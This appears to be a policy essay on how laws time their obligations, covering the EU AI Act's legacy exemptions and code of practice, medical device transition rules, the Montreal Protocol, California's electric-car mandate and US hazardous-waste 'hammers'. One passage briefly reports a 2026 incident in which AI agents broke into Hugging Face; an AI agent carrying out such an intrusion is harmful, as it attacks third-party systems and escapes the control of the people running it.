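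Authorities may also have trouble finding out what has changed. An inspector in 2030 would need to compare the current system with the November 2027 version, which the exemption does not require anyone to have kept. Providers of exempt older systems also do not have to enter them in the EU's public register. Legislators did keep a shorter entry for systems that providers classify as not high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection authorities, had warned that removing those systems from the register would tempt providers to claim exemptions to avoid scrutiny.

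### What medical device makers may change

The EU has more experience with this kind of line in medical devices. A manufacturer can keep selling a legacy device under its old certificate only if it has made no significant change to the design or intended purpose since 26 May 2021. *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), from the Medical Device Coordination Group of national governments' representatives, explains the limits with flowcharts and dozens of examples. The guidance is not legally binding, but the AI Act's exemption has nothing comparable yet.

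| Kind of change | Not significant | Significant |
|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | Bug fixes, security updates | A new or heavily modified architecture |
| Algorithms | Changes that leave diagnosis and treatment alone | Changes that affect how the device works and may alter diagnosis or treatment |
| Screen and controls | New languages, colours or layouts | A touchscreen instead of a keyboard |
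| Automation | Faster processing | An algorithm that replaces input the user had to give |
| Purpose | Dropping a use | Adding a disease, a group of patients or a new kind of user |

By analogy, a recruitment system that ranks people differently after retraining has probably changed significantly, because its ranking is the equivalent of a diagnosis. The analogy is useful but does not bind anyone applying the AI Act.

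Even this detailed guidance leaves some doubt about which algorithm changes are significant. Under its text, a change is significant only if it could affect diagnosis or treatment, or makes the device riskier on balance. The question in the software flowchart is only whether there is a "change of an algorithm". A cautious manufacturer that follows the flowchart may decide against an update that the text would allow.

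The manufacturer has to justify its own assessment and show it to an authority on request. If it has a notified body, it can ask that body to confirm in writing that a planned change is not significant. A hiring software company has no notified body to ask, so it has to decide alone and may find out years later that an authority disagrees.

Legacy devices also remain under much closer supervision than exempt AI systems will. They must still meet the old directives, along with the new law's rules on registration, monitoring and incident reporting. No earlier AI law covers exempt AI systems. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to them, but don't require the risk management or accuracy testing that the AI Act adds.

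### The price of improving an exempt product

An exemption that ends when a product changes significantly makes improving the product more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying with the AI Act would cost a provider €300,000 and that a better model would add €200,000 to its profit. A provider that already complies will install the better model, but an exempt provider will not, because losing the exemption would cost more than the model would bring in. It may instead hold back improvements until together they are worth more than €300,000.

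Under the medical device rules, this can hold back safety improvements too. The guidance treats adding an alarm system to a device as a significant change, but not adding a red light to an existing audible alarm. Before the 2023 revision, the consultancy OpenRegulatory complained that a change could become significant just because it required a new safety measure, and argued that the test should be whether the device had become riskier overall. The revised guidance moved towards that test with a criterion based on whether a change worsens the balance of benefit and risk. It also exempts corrections that a national authority has assessed and accepted.

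Under the original end date of May 2024, a manufacturer that stayed with its old certificate would have kept its design largely fixed for three years. The device deferrals extended this to more than six and a half years for implants and other high-risk devices, and more than seven and a half for the rest. A manufacturer that wanted to make a bigger change sooner needed a certificate under the new law, so the shortage of notified bodies held back even firms that were willing to pay for one.

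Most evidence that manufacturers put off improvements is indirect. The rush to renew old certificates shows that they valued their old status, but a firm can renew a certificate without having any improvement to hold back. A better test would compare how often manufacturers updated legacy devices and newly certified ones of the same type. Without that comparison, the size of this clear incentive is unknown.

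For AI, the worst case is a fault in the exempt system. The 2026 amendment allows providers of any AI system, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. Suppose the recruitment company does this in 2028 and finds that its system marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Discrimination law gives it a strong reason to fix the problem, but the fix may require a redesign that ends the exemption. Article 111(2) has no equivalent of the device rule for corrections that an authority has accepted. Because the amendment allows the check but doesn't require it, a company that suspects such a bias may prefer not to look for it.

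The pace of AI makes it hard for providers to keep their products frozen. A hip implant can sell for a decade without changing, but customers may abandon hiring software that falls two years behind its rivals. If METR's trend carries over to such products even in part, many providers will redesign their systems within a few years and lose the exemption without any new law. The exemption will probably last longest where buyers rarely change suppliers, as with banks and their scoring systems, and where an old model still works well enough. Some buyers may prefer an exempt system because it spares them the Act's duties for users.

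## Updating the requirements without moving the date

Legislators can make a law less likely to go out of date by fixing only the date and the result firms must achieve, and leaving the technical detail to a separate document that can be revised within months. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control, but leaves the methods to a code of practice. The code's drafters can revise it when models change without altering the date or the duty.

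This solves only part of the problem. Firms can't prepare fully until the detail arrives, as the late standards for high-risk AI showed. Companies that would have lobbied for a later date can also lobby for weaker requirements, which attracts less public attention.

### Who writes the detail

The AI Act uses several instruments for this purpose.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Speed | Legal effect |
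|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Experts in the standards organisations, by consensus | 41 months from the request to the Official Journal for the first AI Act standard | Presumption of compliance |
| Code of practice | Outside experts, with input from firms and others | Just over 11 months for the first | Helps a firm to demonstrate compliance |
| Guidelines | The Commission | About three months from consultation to publication for those on general-purpose models | Not binding, but a guide to enforcement |
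| Delegated act | The Commission | Parliament and the Council have three to six months to object | Binding |
| Common rules to replace a failed code | The Commission, with a committee of national governments | Not needed so far for general-purpose models | Binding |

Standards take a long time partly because they give firms so much protection. According to the European Commission, a presumption of compliance shifts the burden of proof, so an authority has to show that a firm that followed the standard still broke the law. The Commission therefore has good reason to check each standard closely before accepting it.

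Delegated acts suit details that are likely to go out of date, such as the threshold above which models face the strictest duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models. The Commission can change the number without reopening the Act.

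### A code of practice for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The new duties were to apply from 2 August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, and a code of practice explaining how to meet them was due three months earlier.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, started work on the code in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. More than 1,400 people and organisations took part, according to the European Commission, and the experts went through over 1,600 written submissions. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, reported that the deadline of 2 May 2025 passed without a code. In early July, PYMNTS's *European Commission Delays Release of AI Act’s Code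 of Practice* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that a delay until the end of the year was under discussion.

The Commission received the final code on 10 July, 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began. It also ruled out pausing the Act's timetable, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025). The code had been due three months before the duties began, so it still arrived in time despite the delay. If legislators had made it due on the day the duties began, the same delay would have left developers without it for almost ten weeks.

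The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every developer of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models may pose systemic risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

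Legislators also included a fallback in Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which let the Commission write binding common rules if there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025. Companies that disliked the draft code had to consider that the Commission's version might be worse. But the Commission had no obligation to use this power, and any common rules would have come after the duties had started, so the fallback did more to protect the content of the rules than the date.

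For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the new duties. The AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. It adopted the procedural rules for investigations on 20 July, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026), so they were ready less than two weeks before its power to fine began.

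The lawyer Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The firm had found the Office very cooperative until then. The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

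Those questions followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Legislators could hardly have described such an incident in 2024, but the Act needed no amendment to cover it, because the duty to reduce systemic risks already extended to cyberattacks and to AI acting outside human control. Banning nudification apps did require an amendment, because the Act names each prohibited practice.

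Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, by which time many of these models will probably be out of use. Unlike most older high-risk systems, these models have no permanent exemption, so nobody needs to decide whether an update counts as a significant change. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission's guidelines don't require developers to retrain an old model if that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but developers have to disclose and justify this.

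### Why this date held

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models faced the same calls for a pause in 2025, but in November the Commission proposed delaying only the high-risk rules. Firms under those rules were waiting for standards, and some also needed certifiers. A developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, none of which needs outside approval. The safety duties are harder to meet, but the companies that face them employ many of the world's experts on the subject.

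Enforcement was also simpler. The European Parliament and Council of the EU confirmed in the 2026 amendment that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, so no national government could delay the start by failing to set up an authority. The Commission also oversees far fewer companies. Only 26 signed the code at first, whereas thousands of firms may sell or use high-risk systems. Even so, a policy specialist at SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement.

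The experts who drafted the code could also publish a text that some participants rejected, after listening to everyone, whereas a standards committee needs consensus.

The year without fines made it easier for the EU to keep the date. It resembles Medicare's lenient first year of ICD-10, except that legislators wrote most of it into the Act from the start. Although fines could not begin until August 2026, the earlier date had some force because companies had to decide by August 2025 whether to sign a public document that the Commission could later hold them to. But signing is easy, and outsiders can't tell how much companies changed in that first year, because the AI Office worked mainly through private talks with them. It expects to continue the talks and to use its formal powers when they fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models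 under AI Act*.

The date might have held without the code, since the GDPR started on time despite late guidance and the basic duties for AI models involve similar paperwork. The code probably mattered most for the safety duties, which are vague enough that companies could have argued, as makers of high-risk systems did, that nobody had told them how to comply.

### What the code lacks

A company that follows the code does not get the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give it. It can use the code as evidence, but the Commission may still conclude that it broke the law. According to the European Parliament, no standards have been requested for general-purpose models, and the Commission presents the code as a comparable tool.

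The missing presumption matters less for these models than it would for hiring software. A company selling hiring software across Europe could face a different authority in each country, and a presumption would bind them all. A model developer faces only the Commission, which endorsed the code and has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it. The Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for doing what the code recommends. A court could still disagree with the Commission, and the code does not protect developers from copyright suits by authors.

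A voluntary code also can't bind a company that refuses to sign. Meta, which refused, has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, so it probably faces more questions. The Commission can give a code *general validity* across the EU, but the Act doesn't specify how that would affect companies that never signed.

There are also objections to how quickly the code was written. An essay in Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the third draft went beyond the duties in the Act, and that approving it unchanged would exceed the Commission's powers. The Commission answers that the code adds no obligations because nobody has to sign it. This is legally correct, but refusing to sign brings closer scrutiny, so the choice isn't entirely free. Critics could also complain that the code asks too little, since model developers had their own workshops with the drafters while most other participants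 sent written comments and attended large online meetings. Fewer people would notice an easier safety test than a one-year delay.

### The Montreal Protocol

Some laws allow the date itself to change, and under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, it moved earlier. The treaty first required industrialised countries to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, which were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They then had to halve that use by 1998. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end it by 2000, and in Copenhagen two years later they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries got about ten years longer.

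The Montreal Protocol requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. Before each assessment, they convene panels of specialists to report on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the cost and availability of substitutes. Governments then consider whether to adjust the timetable. They adopted the London changes "on the basis of assessments", according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). If governments can't reach consensus, they can adopt changes by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries.

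An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after formal notice, under the treaty clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The changes that governments adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 were due to enter into force eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996).

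Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment that each country must ratify. Governments agreed in 1999 to control the solvent bromochloromethane, and that amendment entered into force in 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. Even then it bound only the countries that had ratified it. The treaty's drafters made it easy to tighten limits that governments had already accepted in principle, but still required ratification for new commitments.

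The 1996 deadline came with a narrow exemption for *essential uses*, which had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and have no acceptable alternative. A company's government had to nominate the use, an expert panel reviewed the request, and the member countries approved a specific quantity for specific years. The best-known case was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. Because patients could keep their inhalers, nobody had a reason to postpone the deadline for refrigerators on their account.

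Exemptions can grow when the test for granting them is looser. Governments first agreed to end most uses of methyl bromide, a farm pesticide, in industrialised countries by 2010, and later brought the date forward to 2005. But they also allowed exemptions where losing the pesticide would cause "significant market disruption". For 2005, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Governments kept the date, but much of the pressure to postpone it led to exemptions instead.

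The procedure alone doesn't explain the success with CFCs. The evidence of harm became much stronger after 1987, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. In Puller's terms, such a firm stood to gain from a strict rule. Bringing a date forward is also hard on companies that planned for the old one. Those preparing for 2000 had just over three years' notice of the 1996 deadline.

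### California's electric car mandate

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) ordered the largest carmakers to produce cars that emit no exhaust pollution, starting in 1998. In practice this meant battery-electric cars. CARB also scheduled a review every two years to hear from interested parties and follow the technology, according to Collantes in *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*.

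The board left the rule alone at its first two reviews, and then began to relax it.

| Year of decision | Requirement for zero-emission cars |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2% of each large carmaker's production from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003 |
| 1996 | Nothing until 2003, then 10% |
| 1998 | 10% from 2003, but very clean petrol cars and other partial credits could make up as much as 6 of the 10 points |
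| 2001 | Between 4,450 and 15,450 cars across the industry, starting in 2003 |

The 1990s reviews took account of the evidence. In 1995 a panel of independent battery experts advised CARB that better batteries would not be commercially available by 1998, and in February 1996 CARB's staff proposed dropping the early stages and keeping the 10% requirement for 2003. This was reasonable on engineering grounds, but it meant that carmakers had seen two of the three steps dropped before the first car was due, and had little reason to believe the third would stay.

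A regulator can defend a rule and weaken it at the same time, as the board did in its 2000 review. With thousands of letters from electric-car owners on display, the board voted unanimously to keep the mandate, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026). At the same meeting, it told its staff to propose changes to address cost, weak demand and the shortage of electric cars, according to CARB's *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions*. Carmakers controlled part of the evidence for those changes, since the shortage was partly due to how few electric cars they made. The following year's changes cut the requirement to at most 15,450 cars, whereas ten percent of sales would have been roughly 100,000 at 1990s levels.

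Carmakers then sued, and in 2002 a federal judge blocked enforcement for the 2003 and 2004 model years. CARB rewrote the rule again in 2003. Before a later review, the largest carmakers again asked for more time, according to Automotive Fleet, and complained that energy companies and governments had not built enough hydrogen fuelling stations.

CARB's defenders can point out that the technology advanced more slowly than regulators expected, and that the rule may have prompted General Motors to build its EV1 electric car, as Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) argues. The partial credits rewarded cleaner conventional cars and hybrids, so the mandate reduced some pollution even in its weaker form. No review procedure could have produced a cheap, long-range battery in 1998, but the procedure did affect what carmakers could gain by waiting.

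### Comparing the reviews

| | Montreal Protocol | California mandate | AI code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least every four years | Every two years | At least every two years |
| Who assesses | International panels of experts | CARB's staff, with public hearings and battery experts | The AI Office |
| Main evidence | Damage to the ozone layer, and substitutes | Batteries, cost and demand | Technology, risks and experience with the rules |
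| Who decides | Member governments | CARB's board | The Commission, after hearing national governments |
| What can change | Dates and quantities | Dates and quantities | The methods of complying |
| Direction of change | Earlier, for CFCs | Later and smaller | No record yet |

Reviews under both the Montreal Protocol and California's rule could tighten or loosen the timetable, though the treaty's wording leans towards further reductions. The evidence the reviews considered had more influence on their direction than the wording did. The Montreal panels reported on the harm as well as the substitutes, so each review could produce reasons to go faster. California's reviews dealt mostly with whether carmakers were ready, so the best possible finding was that the existing date could stay.

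Whether firms prepare depends partly on whether they expect the next review to relax the rule or tighten it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing now costs a firm 10. If the firm waits for the review and the rule doesn't change, starting late raises the cost to 12. If the review relaxes the rule, the firm pays nothing. With a 40% chance of relaxation, the expected cost of waiting is 7.2, so the firm waits. Waiting has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of relaxation is above one in six. Now suppose the review can't relax the rule but has a 20% chance of bringing the date forward, which would raise the cost of a late start to 30. The expected cost of waiting is then 15.6, so the firm prepares now.

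Relief for hard cases also differed. An asthma inhaler could get an exemption without affecting any other product. When California's board faced an obstacle to battery cars, it changed the requirement for all the large carmakers, including any that might have met the original one.

The AI code's reviews are safer than California's in one respect, because they cannot move the date or remove the duties in the Act. But the code's content is less protected. The AI Office's staff will hear mostly from the developers the code covers, and nothing in Article 56 prevents a review from making the code easier to comply with. The first review is due by the summer of 2027, around the time the developers of older models have to comply.

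The EU's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent AI experts who support enforcement (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), could be a counterweight to developers. If the panel published an assessment of new risks before each review, as the ozone experts do, the AI Office would have to consider reasons for stricter methods alongside the developers' reasons for easier ones.

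## Tying dates to preparations: triggers, backstops and default penalties

Medical device makers had to wait for notified bodies, and providers of high-risk AI had to wait for standards. In both cases legislators moved the date so that firms wouldn't bear the consequences of someone else's lateness. A law can instead set out in advance what will happen if the preparations are late. It can use a *trigger*, an event such as a finding that standards are ready, which starts the countdown to the date of application. A trigger usually comes with a *backstop date*, on which the duty applies even if the event hasn't happened. Or the law can keep the date fixed and set a *default penalty*, an automatic consequence for missing it.

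### The trigger proposed for the AI Act

The Commission's November 2025 proposal made the trigger for the high-risk duties a Commission decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would begin six months after the decision for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Even without a decision, they would begin no later than the backstop dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

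| Commission's decision | Annex III duties begin | Annex I duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| None | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

A decision on 1 March 2027 would have meant that the duties for hiring software began three months before the backstop. A decision after 2 June would not have changed the start date for Annex III, and one after 2 August would not have changed it for either group. Companies were therefore not guaranteed the full six months. If the support had arrived in October 2027, a hiring software company would have had two months to use it.

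The trigger could have brought the Annex III date forward by ten months at most. If the proposal had become law on 27 July 2026, when the real amendment did, and the Commission had decided the same day, the duties would have begun on 27 January 2027. But the standard on risk management will probably not be ready until about the end of August 2027. A Commission that waited for the full set of standards would have missed both cut-offs for bringing the duties forward, and the backstops would have applied.

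However, the Commission could have published guidelines, declared them sufficient and started the countdown without any standard on accuracy. Under its proposal, the support "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and Commission guidelines, but the text did not specify which of these were necessary or what would make them adequate.

### Why legislators preferred fixed dates

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU kept the Commission's diagnosis almost word for word in the regulation they signed in July 2026. They rejected only the remedy, deleting the trigger and making the two backstops the actual dates.

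Parliament and the Council explained this choice in the text only by mentioning legal certainty, but the objections to the trigger are fairly easy to infer.

One drawback of triggers is uncertainty. In early 2027, a company would not have known whether its duties began in September or December. Nor would it have known which of its products were exempt, because the proposal tied the cut-off for older systems to the same moving date. A company planning to launch a hiring tool in October 2027 could have found out in March that it would miss the exemption by a month. The EU's drafting manual warns against such dates for this reason.

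The other objection is that the Commission would have judged its own guidelines. It could have waited under pressure from industry, or declared thin guidance adequate under pressure from Parliament. The trigger would also have given companies with experts on the standards committees a reason to slow the work, because each month of delay would have postponed their duties, up to the backstop, without any vote. Creating that incentive is unwise even if nobody has slowed the standards on purpose so far.

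The best argument for a trigger is that the duty starts only when the preparations are ready, whereas a fixed date requires legislators to guess when that will be. They guessed wrong about August 2026 and may have guessed wrong again. But a trigger with a backstop doesn't remove this problem, because the backstop is also a fixed date. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will have to enforce the date without them or pass another amendment under either design. A trigger without a backstop would avoid that choice, but the duty might never begin.

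The main difference between the two texts is that the trigger could have started the duties early. If the standards had come quickly, people applying for jobs and loans would have been protected some months sooner. The Commission would also have stated publicly that firms had what they needed, which would have made it harder to ask for more time afterwards. Parliament and the Council gave up these benefits for a date that firms would know in advance, but the loss was probably small, given how late the standards were.

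### The 1984 hazardous waste amendments

The United States has more experience with default penalties, which American lawyers call *hammers*. The best known are in RCRA, a law on hazardous waste. In 1976 Congress gave the EPA 18 months to write rules for such waste. The EPA missed the deadline, campaigners sued, and the agency issued the rules in three stages between 1980 and 1982, under a court order. According to *An Overview of RCRA* (Hill, 1991), a guide to the law by an EPA lawyer, Congress had come to doubt that the agency could run an effective program.

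Congress responded with the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, which made it illegal, in stages, to put hazardous waste in the ground unless the waste met treatment standards that the EPA had yet to write. If the EPA had set no standard by the deadline, a factory could not bury its waste even if it had treated the waste thoroughly.

| Months after enactment | Date | Wastes | Consequence if the EPA had no rule |
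|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 November 1986 | Certain solvents and dioxins | Ban |
| 32 | 8 July 1987 | Liquids high in cyanide, toxic metals, acid or PCBs, and some other wastes | Ban |
| 45 | 8 August 1988 | First third of the other listed wastes | Restrictions |
| 55 | 8 June 1989 | Second third | Restrictions |
| 66 | 8 May 1990 | All the rest | Ban |

The restrictions in 1988 and 1989 became known as the "soft" hammer. A company could still send its waste to a landfill or a waste pond, but only if the site met the standards for new sites, which generally meant at least two liners, a system to collect leaking liquid, and groundwater monitoring. The company also had to certify that it had looked for treatment capacity and that disposal was the only practical option. The "hard" hammer was the ban, which would replace the restrictions for any waste that still had no rule in May 1990, so the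 soft hammer could last 21 months at most.

An ordinary deadline for a regulator gives industry little reason to help, because a company that dislikes the coming rule gains from every month of delay. A hammer, a default restriction that takes effect if the regulator misses its deadline, reverses this incentive. Porter (1986), then the EPA's assistant administrator for waste, wrote that hammers were typically more "draconian" than the agency's normal requirements. Chemical companies therefore wanted the EPA's rules on time, and the EPA wanted to avoid the economic disruption of banning disposal of waste that factories produced every day.

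Congress also planned for the possibility that the rules would arrive before there were enough treatment plants. The EPA could postpone the ban on a particular waste until the earliest date when there would be enough capacity, but by no more than two years. This was a limited trigger with a backstop, except that the EPA had to name a date. A company with a binding contract for new capacity could get another year, renewable once, if the capacity was late for reasons outside the company's control. The longest possible delay was four years, and meanwhile the waste could go only to landfills and ponds that met the higher standards. The original transition rules for medical devices gave manufacturers no comparable way to delay, apart from waivers for individual devices.

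### Whether the EPA met its dates

Hill reports that the EPA issued all of these treatment standards on time. The EPA announced the last of the five scheduled rules on 8 May 1990, the day the final ban would otherwise have begun (EPA 1990), so the deadline probably determined when it finished.

The 1984 law set dozens of other deadlines, most without a hammer. *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists 76, eight of them with hammers. By April 1988 the EPA had completed the work for three of the four hammer deadlines that had come due, and for 24 of about 60 others. If Hill is right, the missed hammer deadline did not concern the treatment standards. The gap is wide, but four cases are too few for a reliable success rate.

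A closer comparison is with wastes that the EPA classified as hazardous after 1984. It had six months to set treatment standards for each of these, but Congress attached no hammer. The EPA missed those deadlines and an environmental group sued, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The agency agreed to a schedule in court, and did not finish the rules addressing this and another lawsuit until 1998. The same agency was writing the same kind of standard under the same law, and it met its deadlines only when there was a hammer. The comparison is imperfect, because the EPA had two to five and a half years for the older wastes, far more than six months.

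The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty* examines more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and finds that the EPA missed 84% of those with a definite date, by an average of 4.3 years. The institute campaigns against regulation, but environmental groups have often complained about the EPA's missed deadlines too.

Meeting the deadlines held up some other work. The EPA told GAO that they limited its freedom to deal with other priorities, such as cleaning up contaminated sites. About 2,500 facilities might need a cleanup, and the agency had not yet set goals for that work. GAO described the experience with statutory deadlines as mixed and preferred a long-term plan with measurable goals and regular reports to Congress. That would have put less pressure on the EPA, but in the 1970s the agency had already missed a deadline that carried no consequences. A fairer criticism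 is that writing rules on time didn't make companies follow them. GAO found that only about half of land disposal facilities complied with the hazardous waste rules it examined.

### The quality of the rules

Drug reviewers may have approved riskier medicines when a deadline was close, and the same worry applies to an agency writing standards under threat of a default penalty. In one relevant case, a federal appeals court in 1989 accepted the EPA's decision to base its standards on the best treatment technology available, but ordered it to explain the decision better. The EPA published a fuller explanation in February 1990. The correction was minor and didn't delay the schedule.

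The legal challenge to the May 1990 rule was more serious. The EPA had set treatment standards for wastes that count as hazardous because of a property such as being corrosive or flammable. The court ruled that companies also had to deal with other toxic substances the wastes might contain, so the agency had to reconsider standards it had already issued.

At least some of the gaps were deliberate, although they look like evidence of haste because the rule came out on the last day. Hill explains that the EPA let companies dilute certain wastes in systems covered by water pollution law because it feared that a stricter rule would disrupt those systems for little benefit. Another year might not have changed that decision. In 1997 GAO also reported that the restrictions could have negative effects when applied to waste from cleanups. Congress had designed them mainly for waste that factories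 were still producing, so this problem may have come from the law as much as from the EPA's work.

The hammers probably did less harm to quality than REACH's filing deadlines, which companies met with thousands of weak dossiers. Companies could and did challenge the EPA's rules in court, whereas most REACH dossiers went unchecked for years. Still, measuring the effect would require comparing these standards with similar ones that the agency wrote without time pressure, and nobody seems to have done that.

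### A default that makes industry cooperate

The law article *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) defends hammers, arguing that their main value today is in changing how companies behave. Its evidence comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis.

Congress wrote strict standards for checking that mortgage borrowers could repay. Many of these would take effect 18 months after the new consumer finance agency opened, unless the agency had issued its own rules. Congress also required the agency's rules to take effect within a year of issue, so lenders could not keep lobbying for extensions. Lenders supplied a great deal of data, and the agency used some of it, for example to adjust fee limits for small loans. According to Lipton, no lawsuits followed, and mortgage industry groups later asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

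Congress told the Federal Reserve to keep the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases "reasonable and proportional" to cost, but set no figure to apply in the meantime. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction and settled on 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price. Lipton suspects that it feared a lawsuit from the banks, which had nothing to lose because fees would have been uncapped if a court had struck down the rule. Merchants sued instead, seeking a lower cap, and in 2025 a federal court in North Dakota cancelled the rule. The case is on appeal. Another Dodd-Frank rule, on executive pay, was due nine months after the law passed and had still not appeared when Lipton wrote.

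Two contrasting rules are too few to prove the point, especially when the person making the argument chose them. Mortgage lenders had little public sympathy in 2010, so they might have cooperated anyway. But the logic is sound, and it matches the hazardous waste case, where industry had its own reasons to want the rules on time.

### Common specifications and other fallbacks

A law can also provide a substitute when the planned preparation fails, which is a milder default than a penalty. The AI Act does this for missing standards. Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt *common specifications*, its own technical rules, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate. It must also expect that no suitable standard will be available within a reasonable period. Firms that follow the specifications get the same presumption of compliance as they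 would from a standard, while other firms must show that their own solution is at least equivalent. Once the missing standard is available, the Commission withdraws the specifications it replaces.

The Commission did not use this power in time for the original high-risk date. The standards missed their April 2025 deadline, yet in July 2026 Parliament and the Council still listed common specifications among the things that were late. The fallback guidelines the Commission is drafting don't carry the presumption.

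Common specifications can work. In July 2022 the Commission adopted them for certain high-risk diagnostic tests, including those for HIV and hepatitis. AI may be harder, because writing a specification for the accuracy of hiring software requires much the same expertise as writing the standard, and many of the experts are already on the standards committees. The Commission may also have worried that publishing its own text would discourage those committees from finishing theirs.

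The main weakness is that the Commission "may" use the power but doesn't have to. It faces no consequences for leaving the power unused, so firms can't plan on it. In the 2026 amendment, the legislators wrote a fallback that needs no decision, but only for machinery. Makers of machines with AI in them can rely on the AI Act's standards or common specifications until equivalents exist under the machinery rules. That helps only if the AI Act's own standards arrive. Elsewhere the legislators reduced the Commission's powers by removing its power, in the original Act, to give codes of practice general validity across the EU, and by replacing a compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one.

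A stronger fallback for high-risk AI could use the draft standards. The law could provide that, if no final standard is available a year before the duties begin, a firm following the latest public draft is presumed to comply until a final standard is available. Firms would have a text to work from, and experts who disliked the draft would have a reason to finish a better one. A poor draft could gain legal force, so the Commission would need the power to reject it with reasons.

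### What legislators can undo

Legislators can repeal a default penalty as easily as they can move a date, and Kydland and Prescott's argument suggests that they will want to if the consequences look bad enough. The automatic lapse of old medical device certificates, due in May 2024, was close to a default penalty, and Parliament and the Council removed it in about ten weeks.

The reply is that repeal at least requires a visible act. How much this is worth depends on the design.

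| Design | What it takes to delay the duty |
|---|---|
| Trigger without a backstop | Unfinished preparations |
| Trigger with a backstop | Unfinished preparations until the backstop, then an amending law |
| Fixed date | An amending law |
| Default penalty | An amending law, or sometimes a decision by the regulator |

With a trigger, a duty can slip for years without anyone having to defend the delay. To repeal a default, legislators must propose a text, vote on it and accept the blame. The EU still postponed its rules on medical devices, diagnostics, deforestation and AI, usually by large majorities. A public vote deters politicians only if some voters or companies will object to the result.

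The hazardous waste hammers had another advantage. Congress never had to decide whether to let the ban take effect, because the EPA could prevent it by finishing its own work. Keeping the certificates from lapsing in 2024 would have taken dozens of notified bodies and thousands of manufacturers, so no single body could have done it. A default is more likely to stay in force if the people it puts under pressure can do the work needed to avoid it.

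Companies also had reason to believe that the ban would take effect, because by the spring of 1990 they had seen Congress let one harsh deadline stand. The 1984 law gave the owners of existing waste ponds four years to fit double liners and leak collection, with some exceptions, or stop using them for hazardous waste. Hill reports that this forced more than 90% of the ponds to close.

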